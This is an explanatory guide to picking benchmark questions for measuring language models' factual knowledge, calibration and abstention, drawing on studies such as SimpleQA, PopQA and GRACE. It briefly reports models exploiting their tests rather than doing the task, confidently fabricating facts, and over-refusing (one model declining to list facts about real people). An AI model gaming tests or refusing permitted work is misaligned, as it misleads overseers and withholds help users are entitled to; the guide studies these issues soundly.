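# How to Choose Test Questions for Measuring What Language Models Know and Cannot Know

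## What it means to measure what a model knows

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people often ask them factual questions. A model learns many facts in training but misses many others, and its false answers read as smoothly as its true ones. Developers and researchers therefore test models on fixed sets of questions, called benchmarks, and count the right answers. Many of these tests also look for signs that a model is about to be wrong, such as declining to answer or stating low confidence. Both results depend heavily on which questions are in the set.

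The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) defines a model as knowing a fact if it assigns the correct answer a probability above a set threshold under every phrasing of the question in the test. The survey separately classifies facts that pass under some phrasings and fail under others, because the model has stored these facts but whether it produces them depends on the wording.

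### Learned, unlearned and unknowable

A current model will answer George Washington when asked who was the first president of the United States, because training text repeats the fact so often that the model has learned it. We can be much less sure that it will know which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The answer is Idaho, and Wikipedia has an article on the hall of fame, so a model could have learned the fact, but it may not have.

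A question is unanswerable if there is no answer the model could correctly give. Some unanswerable questions are about private facts that no training text contains, such as what the user ate for breakfast this morning. Others are about events after training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives their knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training text ends, as June 2026, so neither model can know from training who won a Senate race that November. A question may also rest on a false premise, as in "When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" (she won two).

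Here, a question is unanswerable if the model cannot answer it, even if some people can. The survey's outermost class is narrower and holds only what no human knows. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 200 multiple-choice questions, includes a question about the colour of a kiosk at a particular Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026, which anyone who walked past that day could answer.

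A wrong answer means something different in each case. If a model misses the Washington question, the problem is in how it retrieves the fact or reads the question. If it names the wrong state for the rodeo hall of fame, it lacks the knowledge and has also failed to flag that it does; more training text might fill the gap. No training text will supply the answer to the breakfast question, so the only good response is an abstention, such as "I don't know", or in Curie's case a correction of the question.

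The unlearned region is large. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested models on a bank of obscure facts in several languages, and every model did not know between 67% and 93% of the facts in each language. Models from different families also missed largely the same facts. When two models were compared, both missed 75% to 91% of the facts that at least one of them missed. Someone who fills a test with obscure facts can therefore expect low scores from nearly every model. The edge of the unknowable region is less sharp than a cutoff date suggests. The survey cites work in which LLaMA2, whose training text ran to 2022, tended to answer with data from 2019.

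### Answering from memory and answering with search

A model answers from memory when it can use only its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a benchmark that tests this ability, which it calls parametric factuality. Many deployed systems can also search the web. A test with search measures other skills: whether the model searches when it should, writes a useful query, picks a reliable page and reads it correctly. Search also changes what is knowable. A model with search can look up the winner of the November race, but it still cannot find the answer to the breakfast question.

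Models that answer more questions correctly from memory do not always do better with search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored fifteen models on separate memory and search tests. GPT-5 got 55.8% right from memory and 77.7% with search, while Claude 4.5 Opus got 30.6% and 73.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same on both, 63.2% and 63.9%, which put it second from memory and thirteenth with search. The gaps between these scores do not measure how much search helps, because the tests use different questions and the search test excludes any that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Filters of that kind, all based on Gemini models, may partly explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's lower rank with search, but they cannot easily explain why Claude 4.5 Opus rose from tenth to sixth.

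People use language models both with and without web browsing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), ChatGPT browses the web by default, but many queries sent through OpenAI's API do not use browsing.

### Scoring a small example

Suppose a model receives twelve questions. It declines two and answers the other ten, giving a probability that each answer is right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
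|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | +15 points |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 50% | +30 points |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 50% | −10 points |
| All | 10 | 6 | 60% | +16 points |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right, here 6 of 12, or 50%. The error rate is 4 of 12, or 33%, and the abstention rate is 2 of 12, or 17%. Many benchmarks also report accuracy among attempted answers, which is 6 of 10, or 60%.

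Researchers calculate "hallucination rate" using different denominators. The model's four wrong answers are 33% of all questions and 40% of attempted answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), another knowledge benchmark, defines the rate as the proportion of incorrect guesses when the model does not know the answer. On the toy set, the model failed to answer six questions correctly and guessed on four of them, so its rate by this definition is 67%. Tests of longer replies count wrong claims, or replies with at least one serious error, which gives different rates again.

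Accuracy alone rewards guessing because an abstention scores no better than an error. On the FACTS memory test, OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 57.0% of questions and GPT-5 55.7%. But o3 declined only 1.9% of the questions, while GPT-5 declined 13.3%. Of the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 got 58.2%. Anthropic similarly reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, and so gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

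Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A perfectly calibrated model would be right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, but the toy model is right on only half of the answers it gives at that level. Overconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy. Across the ten answers, the toy model's average confidence is 76% and its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident by 16 percentage points.

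An average of this kind can hide errors that cancel. The model is too sure of its answers at 80% and 90% and not sure enough at 40%. Expected calibration error, or ECE, prevents the cancelling within limits. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the size of the gap in each bin without its sign, and weights each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{average confidence}_b - \text{share right}_b\bigr|$$

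Here *n* is the number of answers and *n_b* the number in bin *b*. With one bin for each row of the table, the ECE is 0.4 × 15 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 20 points. If the evaluator puts the answers at 80% and 40% into one bin, their gaps partly cancel and the ECE drops to 16 points, although the model has not changed. Published ECE values are comparable only if they come from the same binning method.

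For this reason, ffrench-Constant and colleagues rely mainly on the Brier score, which needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting its actual confidence. The toy model scores 0.272, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by assigning 50% to every answer. On ConfidenceBench, five of fifteen real models did worse than a guesser who picks among four options at random and always states 25%.

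Good calibration does not guarantee useful confidence. A model that assigned 60% confidence to each of the ten answers would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help anyone tell which answers to trust. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. The toy model's AUROC is 0.625, while the model that assigns 60% to every answer gets 0.5, the value for pure chance.

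### Two ways of reading confidence

The simplest way to learn a model's confidence is to ask for a percentage along with the answer. This works on any model, even if its owner gives no access to the internals. However, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier evaluations found that models are systematically overconfident, that the prompt strongly affects the confidence they state, and that no way of asking always works best.

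An evaluator can also measure confidence by asking the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its output, and counting how often it gives the same answer. If 80 of 100 replies agree, the evaluator treats that as 80% confidence. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, tried both methods on SimpleQA, their set of short, difficult factual questions. The models consistently overstated their confidence when asked for a percentage. With repeated questioning, OpenAI's o1-preview was close to calibrated, meaning that the frequency of its most common answer roughly matched how often that answer was right. The same model can therefore look overconfident or well calibrated on the same questions, depending on the method.

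Asking a question repeatedly takes many times more compute than asking it once, and a model that has learned a popular error will repeat it consistently. Answers can also vary when the model isn't uncertain, as when it is asked for any composite number below 100 and gives a different correct answer each time. Some purposes may need fewer than a hundred repetitions. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* reports that a single sampled answer was enough to flag unknown facts with 91% to 97% precision, and that only distinguishing well-known from weakly known facts took four or more samples.

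### The 2022 test of whether models "know what they know"

Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study of models with up to 52 billion parameters. In its true/false test, a model first writes an answer to a question. The researchers then show the model the question and that answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and record the probability the model gives to "true", which they call P(True).

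With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, calibration became reasonable, and the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Showing the model several of its own attempts before it judged one of them helped further, at least on short answers. Large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

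The team also trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they would get a question right, called P(IK) for "I know". For training, the team sampled thirty answers to each question in TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, and used the share that were correct as the target. On new trivia questions, the estimates were very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. On a story-completion test, the AUROC was only 0.606, and the estimates were low for nearly everything. A researcher who had tested only on trivia would have wrongly concluded that the model could generally predict which questions it would get right.

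The rodeo question comes from this paper. The 52-billion-parameter model gave the question a P(IK) of 18%, which rose to 78% when the researchers added the Wikipedia article to the prompt. This compares memory and sources more cleanly than the FACTS scores do, because the model and the question stay the same.

It is less clear how much P(IK) reflects a model's own knowledge rather than the general difficulty of a question. To find out, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size trained on different text. Each model's P(IK) averaged 46% to 48% on questions that only it answered correctly, and about 41% on questions that only the other did. The score therefore reflected a model's own knowledge, but only slightly.

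Most of these models had been trained only to predict text, without the further training that turns a model into an assistant. The team also tried a few assistant versions, which looked badly calibrated until a simple adjustment largely fixed the problem. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites a growing body of later work showing that modern models are often systematically overconfident and that reinforcement learning can make their calibration worse. The 2022 results are therefore weak grounds for trusting a current chatbot's stated confidence.

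### Stress tests and representative samples

A stress test is a set of questions chosen or written because models are likely to fail them. A representative sample is drawn at random from a defined population of questions, such as everything users asked a chatbot in a given month, so that averages over the sample estimate those of the population. People call both of these tests of what a model knows, or of its factuality, but they can give very different results for the same model. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking got 40% of SimpleQA's questions wrong without web access. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results on prompts meant to resemble real use, 4.5% of the model's factual claims were wrong.

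Those two figures differ in more than the questions, since one counts answers from memory and the other counts claims made with search. But the choice of questions alone can produce a gap that large. Suppose users ask a model 1,000 questions, of which 950 are routine and 50 obscure, and it answers 96% of the routine ones and 40% of the obscure ones correctly. A representative sample will put its accuracy at about 93%, while a stress test of only the obscure questions will put it at 40%. Both figures are correct, but each is badly misleading if a reader takes it for the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that, for one group of deliberately difficult safety tests, "error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

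## Deciding what the result must show and which questions it covers

Before choosing any questions, an evaluator should write down the claim that the result has to support. A score of 70% describes only how the model did on the test. With most sets of test questions, that score cannot support the claim that users get wrong answers to three in ten of their factual questions.

### Matching the set to the claim

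A company that wants to know how often its users get wrong answers needs a representative sample of their questions. A stress test, however large, cannot show this because its error rate partly reflects how hard its authors looked for failures.

A representative sample is a poor way to find out how bad the worst errors are. If a dangerous error occurs once in 10,000 questions, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Someone who writes questions aimed at the suspected failure may find it in an afternoon. That would show that the failure can happen and how serious it is, but not how common it is. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, is similarly cautious about cases in which models exploited their tests instead of doing the intended task. It treats these as examples under particular conditions, not as estimates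 of prevalence. A stress test that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety, because its questions may have targeted the wrong weaknesses.

To check whether developers have fixed a known weakness, such as confusing people who share a name, an evaluator needs many questions about that weakness. Suppose the weakness affects 1% of users' questions and the fix raises accuracy on them from 20% to 90%. Accuracy on a representative sample would rise by only 0.7 percentage points, which is easy to miss. The questions should be new, in case the developers trained on the old ones. The set should also include some ordinary questions, since a model that has learned to be careful with shared names may start declining questions about people with unusual names.

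Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove that in the extreme case a benchmark can miss a model's improvement entirely. They place the benchmark's questions on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and find the widest stretch that contains no question. The benchmark may miss an improvement confined to a stretch no wider than that, however many times the same questions are asked. The programming benchmark HumanEval has 164 questions, but its widest empty stretch covers 16.5% of the scale.

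To compare two models, an evaluator should give both the same questions. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, don't show which model is better, so easy sets are inefficient. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning that the top models' scores were close together. Harder questions can separate the models again, but the choice of hard questions also affects which model wins. A stress test can show that two models differ in some area, but showing that one will give users more right answers still requires a representative sample.

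A test of whether a model recognises its own ignorance needs plenty of questions that the model cannot answer, but it also needs questions that the model can answer. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked three models to list all the facts they knew about each of 100 things that do not exist, such as an underground railway in Dresden. GPT-5.4 made up facts about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. But GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 real people, which the researchers think suggests deliberate abstention rather than missing knowledge. A test made up only of invented things would not have revealed this excess caution, and a model that declined every question would have got a perfect score.

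### How the weights change the score

Even for one model on one topic, "how much the model knows" has no value until someone decides how much each question counts. Suppose model A answers 95% of questions about well-known facts correctly and 30% of questions about obscure ones. If *w* is the share of the total weight that falls on well-known facts, then

$$\text{score} = w \times 95\% + (1-w) \times 30\%$$

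Now suppose that well-known facts make up 90% of users' queries but only 10% of all facts. The model scores 88.5% if we weight by query and 36.5% if we weight by fact. A user who wants to know how often to expect a right answer needs the first figure. Someone who plans to fill a database from the model's memory would care more about the second, because each entry counts once even if nobody looks it up.

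An evaluator can also weight questions by the harm a wrong answer would do. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) lists health, law, finance and security as fields where factual errors can be especially critical. A question's weight is then how often users ask it multiplied by the harm of a wrong answer. Suppose an error about an obscure fact does five times as much harm as one about a well-known fact, perhaps because users are less likely to notice it. The weights become 90 × 1 for well-known facts and 10 × 5 for obscure ones, so well-known facts carry about 64% of the total.

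The choice of weights can also change which model scores higher. Model B gets 90% of well-known facts right, slightly fewer than Model A, but it gets 45% of obscure facts right, which is more than A.

| Weighting | Weight on well-known facts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By query | 90% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| By harm | 64% | 71.8% | 73.9% |
| By fact | 10% | 36.5% | 49.5% |

Model A leads whenever well-known facts carry more than 75% of the weight. On the harm-weighted score, Model B is therefore better when an error about an obscure fact does more than three times as much harm as an error about a well-known one. Nobody can measure that ratio exactly, but an evaluator may be able to say with some confidence whether it is above or below three, which is enough to choose between the models.

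The table scores wrong answers and abstentions the same way, which is a mistake if the aim is to measure harm. If a wrong answer counts as one unit of harm for a well-known fact and five for an obscure one, and neither model ever declines, A does 395 units of harm per 1,000 queries and B does 365. If A instead declines half of the obscure questions it cannot answer, and declining does no harm, its total falls to 220. A is then safer than B, though its accuracy is unchanged. In practice, abstaining can also do harm, since a user who gets no answer about a drug dose may guess. An evaluator who weights by harm should therefore record wrong answers and abstentions separately and assign a harm value to each.

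Sun, Yu and colleagues give a condition under which a mismatch in difficulty cannot reverse a ranking. They compute the average distance, *W*, that a benchmark's questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the target, which is the spread of difficulty the evaluator cares about. If the gap between two models changes by at most *L* for each unit of difficulty, the gap on the benchmark differs from the gap on the target by at most *L* × *W*. A model that leads by more than *L* × *W* on the target will therefore also lead on the benchmark.

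They measured this distance for 25 benchmarks, using an even spread of difficulty as the target, and ten were at least 0.10 away. MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was 0.157 away. If *L* is 1, a model could lead by up to 15 points on evenly spread questions without being guaranteed to lead on MedQA. This is a worst case, and many smaller leads would also hold on MedQA.

They also prove that an even spread is the safest target for an evaluator who doesn't know where on the scale two models differ. But this result depends on the scale, because stretching the hard end changes which sets of questions count as evenly spread. An evaluator who has even rough figures on what users ask should use those instead.

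### What tests by popularity have found

Researchers have usually compared well-known and obscure facts by sorting questions by popularity. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) built a question set called PopQA because popular subjects dominated existing sets. They drew facts at random from Wikidata, a public database, across 16 kinds of relationship, such as who directed a film. They used templates to turn the facts into about 14,000 questions and measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. Because they drew the facts at random, the overall score weights them roughly equally, but it covers only facts in Wikidata that involve those 16 relationships.

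GPT-3, the strongest model Mallen and colleagues tested, got 35% right overall and 19% on the 4,000 least popular questions. GPT-Neo, a 20-billion-parameter model, got 16% on the same 4,000. Larger models were better mainly on popular subjects, and the researchers concluded that making models bigger would do little to improve recall of rare facts in the "long tail". They also found that models could answer some questions correctly without knowing the fact. For example, models can often guess nationality from a name, and accuracy on questions about countries was high even for obscure subjects. An evaluator who wants to measure memory should leave out such questions.

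Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Head-to-Tail* that no existing benchmark represented either what users want to know or world knowledge as a whole, because companies did not publish their query logs and even the largest databases had gaps. So they ranked films, books, scholars and other entities by popularity and divided each ranking into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the total popularity. They measured popularity by views or votes where they could, and otherwise by how much the database recorded about an entity. They wrote 18,171 questions, split equally among the three groups. GPT-4 correctly answered 40.3% of the head questions, 33.4% of the torso questions and 19.0% of the tail questions.

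Of about 7.5 million titles in the film database IMDb, 767 were in the head and more than 99.9% were in the tail. GPT-4 correctly answered 59.3% of film questions about the head, 55.0% about the torso and 10.9% about the tail. Its reported score for films, 41.7%, gives each group equal weight, which is close to weighting by popularity. Weighting each group by the number of titles or people in it would give a score of 11% or 12%. This is the same effect as in the worked example, but with a real model and a gap of about 30 points instead of 52.

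Whether a model appears to make more errors on head or tail questions can depend on the denominator. GPT-4 answered 23.3% of head questions wrongly but 15.9% of tail questions, because it declined to answer tail questions far more often. Among the questions it attempted, its error rate rose from 37% in the head to 46% in the tail.

Newer models know far more, but they still do worse on rarer facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on questions in seven tiers of increasing obscurity. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% overall and 67.4% on the sixth tier, while the best models got about 22% to 28% on the seventh. The two easiest tiers no longer distinguished strong models from one another. Among models of known size, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of nearly 30 points on the fourth tier but only about two on the seventh. The limit Mallen and colleagues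 described still exists, but it now begins at much rarer facts.

Li's overall score is better for comparing models than for saying how much any one model knows. It is a plain average of the scores on seven tiers, and Li assigned questions to tiers by which of six reference models could answer them. The 82.6% is therefore neither the share of queries a model would answer correctly nor the share of facts it knows. Abstentions also lower the score. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, well below the 73.5% of Opus 4.6, and Li attributes this kind of drop more to frequent refusals than to lost knowledge.

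A model may score low on rare facts even when it has learned them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original passage up to the answer and had it supply the answer. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two of them reversed so that the answer was the subject of the original sentence.

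Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. When it answered without reasoning first, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored and 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning before answering raised recall of rare facts by 20.1 percentage points and of popular facts by 11.3. A test with reasoning switched off would therefore exaggerate the difference in recall between popular and rare facts for users who have it switched on. The model may well have stored a smaller share of the facts not found on Wikipedia, which covers fairly prominent ones.

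Scores on "rare" facts are hard to compare across studies because, as the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, research on rare knowledge often uses incompatible definitions and measurements. Braslavski and colleagues report that Wikidata lists 426,449 rivers, but only 40,914 have an English Wikipedia page, and the 81 most popular drew a third of those pages' views in 2024. Those 81 are 0.2% of rivers with a page and 0.02% of rivers in Wikidata, so a score "by fact" depends on which catalogue of facts the evaluator uses.

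Wikipedia page views are also an uncertain guide to queries. For natural disasters, the correlation between views of the English and Chinese pages was only 0.16, so an evaluator who used English page views to weight questions for Chinese users could misjudge which disasters matter to them. What people read on Wikipedia may also differ from what they ask a chatbot, so page views are best used only when the evaluator has no access to real queries.

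### Whether the questions support the claim

In social science, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well language-model benchmarks meet this standard. To find new benchmarks, they used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 522. Then 29 experts screened those by hand and answered a fixed list of questions about each of the 445 that remained. When reviewers assessed 46 papers twice, their agreement was only moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so the review's percentages are approximate. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

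Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and 7.0% used only random sampling. In 55.2%, developers picked at least some items strategically from a defined range of tasks, and in 46.2% they kept items that met some rule. Stress tests are usually built in one of these two ways. Another 12.3% of the benchmarks relied entirely on data that was easy to get. Few of the benchmarks can therefore support a claim about how often a model is right across a whole population of questions. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

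Bean and colleagues distinguish several kinds of validity, three of which bear directly on the choice of questions. Content validity is how fully the questions cover the important parts of what the test claims to measure. A test of "world knowledge" with no questions about medicine, for example, leaves out an important part. Giordano and Razniewski argue that every fixed set of questions has some version of this problem, because it can reveal only the knowledge that its designers thought to ask about. Their benchmark has models list what they know about a subject and checks the list against Wikipedia and other web pages. No model produced more than 35% of the facts in those references. Models may leave out facts they know, so this figure may understate their knowledge.

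Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles real use. Short trivia questions are easy to grade, but Braslavski and colleagues point out that most users want fuller replies, and that it is unclear how well accuracy on short answers carries over to long ones. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks.

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts later performance, and a test that resembles the real task can still lack it. For example, *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which high scores on medical exam questions did not predict performance on real clinical records. Establishing predictive validity requires comparing scores with results outside the test. Bean and colleagues found only 23 papers that compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, although 119 others used tasks that were already realistic.

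The review recommends that designers define what they are measuring, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative items, state the limits of any data they reuse, and check whether models have seen the questions in training. It also recommends using statistics to compare models, analysing the errors, and explaining why the test is valid. When choosing items, designers should sample so that the items represent the whole range of tasks, and should also include items that test known weaknesses of language models, such as sensitivity to rephrasing. Bean and colleagues illustrate the need for representative items with a maths exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger ones.

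The distance that Sun, Yu and colleagues compute is one attempt to quantify validity, but it covers only difficulty, so a set of chemistry questions could match a set of sport questions perfectly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses the scores of many models on many benchmarks to estimate a few underlying abilities that could explain them. Earlier statistical models of this kind, which Kearns adapted, tended to find one dominant ability that mostly reflected model size. Kearns's version accounts for size separately and allows for measurement error. It predicted scores on tests left out of the fitting better than an existing method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size. This approach can help show whether several benchmarks measure the same ability, but not whether their questions resemble the ones users ask.

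## Building a stress test of hard questions

Developers usually collect hard questions by having people write them, testing each one on a model and keeping those the model gets wrong. Researchers call this adversarial collection. SimpleQA is a well-documented example for factual recall, and anyone building a stress test will face most of the problems its makers had to solve.

### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

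OpenAI hired AI trainers, people who write and check material for its models, to browse the web and write short questions with answers. Wei and colleagues required each question to have a single, indisputable answer. A trainer could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right. Asking which city they met in was allowed. The answer had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season. Trainers could not simply add "as of 2023", which the researchers thought would make the set contrived. Each answer needed a link to a supporting web page. Every question had to be answerable as of the end of 2023, so that the test would be fair to any model whose training text ran at least that far.

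Questions also had to be difficult. After writing one, the trainer read responses from four OpenAI models and marked each as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If no response was incorrect, the trainer had to write a new question. For most of the project, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 to get some slightly easier questions that would be informative about smaller models. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes the condition slightly differently, as requiring most questions to make either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate.

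This filter is less strict than it sounds. Suppose each of the four versions of GPT-4 answers a certain question correctly 90% of the time. The chance that at least one is wrong is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) if their responses are independent, and 10% if they always succeed or fail together. The true figure is probably in between. The filter therefore lets through a fair number of questions that GPT-4 usually gets right, and reliably removes only those that all four versions almost never miss. This helps explain how GPT-4o could still answer 38% of the finished set.

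OpenAI then used ChatGPT to catch questions that broke the rules, for example by not specifying a unit, and sent them back to their writers. A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and judged whether the question had only one answer and whether that answer would stay the same over time. OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers differed or the second trainer objected. It also dropped any question whose sources all came from one website. This left 4,326 questions.

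To estimate how many faulty questions remained, a third trainer answered 1,000 of them at random. ChatGPT compared the answers with the key and marked 56 as wrong. The researchers read all 56 and found that ChatGPT had misjudged 15, that seven were incomplete, and that six contradicted the trainer's own source. The other 28 exposed real faults in the data, so Wei and colleagues put the error rate at about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. Others relied on sources that disagree or had two right answers. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

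The true rate could be higher, because the check finds only faults that made the third trainer disagree. It would miss an error if all three trainers trusted the same mistaken source. That could easily happen, since Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions and many other sites copy from it.

The rules also shaped the set's content. A third of the answers are dates and a quarter are people, probably because dates and names are easy to make unambiguous. SimpleQA tests stable, checkable details, with no questions about anything recent and none that call for advice or an explanation.

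### The first scores and SimpleQA Verified

Wei and colleagues published these results, among others, in October 2024.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% |

The researchers used the Claude models to check the filter. The filter had not used any Claude model, so high Claude scores would have meant that the questions were hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude's scores were low, which suggests that the set was hard for models in general. But the check cannot rule out that the filter lowered GPT-4o's score to a lesser degree. Of the questions it attempted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 44.5% right and GPT-4o about 38%. Part of that gap is probably because Claude tended to decline when it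 was unsure. The filter may also have contributed, because it removed questions that GPT-4 reliably answered correctly and kept those that only Claude could answer.

In 2025 researchers at Google published SimpleQA Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, resolved conflicts between sources and improved the instructions for the model that grades the answers. This removed much of the noise in the original, but every question still came from a pool written to trip up OpenAI's models, so the original filter remained. Scores have risen quickly. In November 2025 Google reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the best models no longer fail most of these questions.

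### Other ways to make questions hard

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built AA-Omniscience from 6,000 specialist questions. They come from academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The company chose these topics for their economic importance, so a low score points to gaps that could matter at work, whereas a SimpleQA question might be about the date a country album went gold. When the test came out in late 2025, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. The newsletter writer karozieminski reports that GPT-5.5 later reached 57% accuracy, the highest Artificial Analysis had recorded, but that when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 86% of the time instead of declining. Out of 100 questions, that makes 57 right, 37 wrong and six declined.

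*HalluHard* (2026) tests models over whole conversations. Each conversation opens with one of 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines or code, and continues with follow-ups. The model has to cite a source for its factual claims, and an automated judge fetches the sources to check whether they support the claims. This design can catch errors that single questions miss, as when a model invents a court case in its first reply and builds on it in the next. Scoring is also harder, because the judge has to find and read the right document.

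*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) compares how well models and people judge their own knowledge. Each of its 243 questions has at least five sentences of clues to the same answer, with the hardest clues first. A team can interrupt to answer as soon as it feels confident, but it loses points if it is wrong. Experienced quiz writers wrote the clues while seeing GPT-3.5's current guess and confidence. They had to keep GPT-3.5 from the right answer until the last two sentences, and the researchers encouraged clues that made it confidently wrong. The questions also had to be ones that most people could answer by the end.

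Seventeen human teams and three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B) then played 93 matches. The models were more accurate overall, but the human teams were better at judging when to answer. GPT-4 and GPT-4o interrupted with wrong answers far more often than the human teams, and all the models were overconfident early in a question.

To score this, Sung and colleagues go through a question clue by clue. At clue *t*, let *g* be 1 if the model's guess is right and −1 if it is wrong, let *c* be the model's confidence, and let *h* be the share of human interruptions so far that were correct. The model's calibration error on the question is

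$$\text{CalScore} = 1 - r\bigl(\mathbb{E}_t[(1-h_t)\,g_t\,c_t]\bigr)$$

where *r* rescales the average to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a model is wrong with 80% confidence at the first clue, when *h* is 0. It is then right with 60% confidence when *h* is 0.25, and right with 90% confidence when *h* is 0.75. The three clues contribute −0.80, +0.45 and about +0.23, so one early bluff outweighs two correct answers. The researchers weight early errors heavily because people who don't yet know the answer are poorly placed to spot a false one.

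Two features of the design make the models look worse than they might on ordinary questions. First, writers kept clues that misled GPT-3.5 but had no reason to keep clues that misled people. GPT-3.5 was not one of the competing models, which limits this problem, but many of the same clues probably misled other models from that period. Second, the researchers used older quiz questions, which nobody had written to fool a model, to set the confidence at which each model would interrupt. That threshold may be too low for clues chosen to produce false confidence. GRACE is good evidence that GPT-4 could be badly overconfident where people were not, but weaker evidence of how often this happens.

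Writing questions by hand is slow, so some researchers have tried to automate the search. In *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, Wang and Lu (2026) had one model question another and learn from the responses what to ask next. The questioner earns a reward whenever the other model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about which words to produce, changes sharply from one response to the next. Wang and Lu take an entropy of 40 or less to mean that the model knows the answer and 170 or more to mean that it doesn't. Only about a fifth of some 2,000 responses fell in between.

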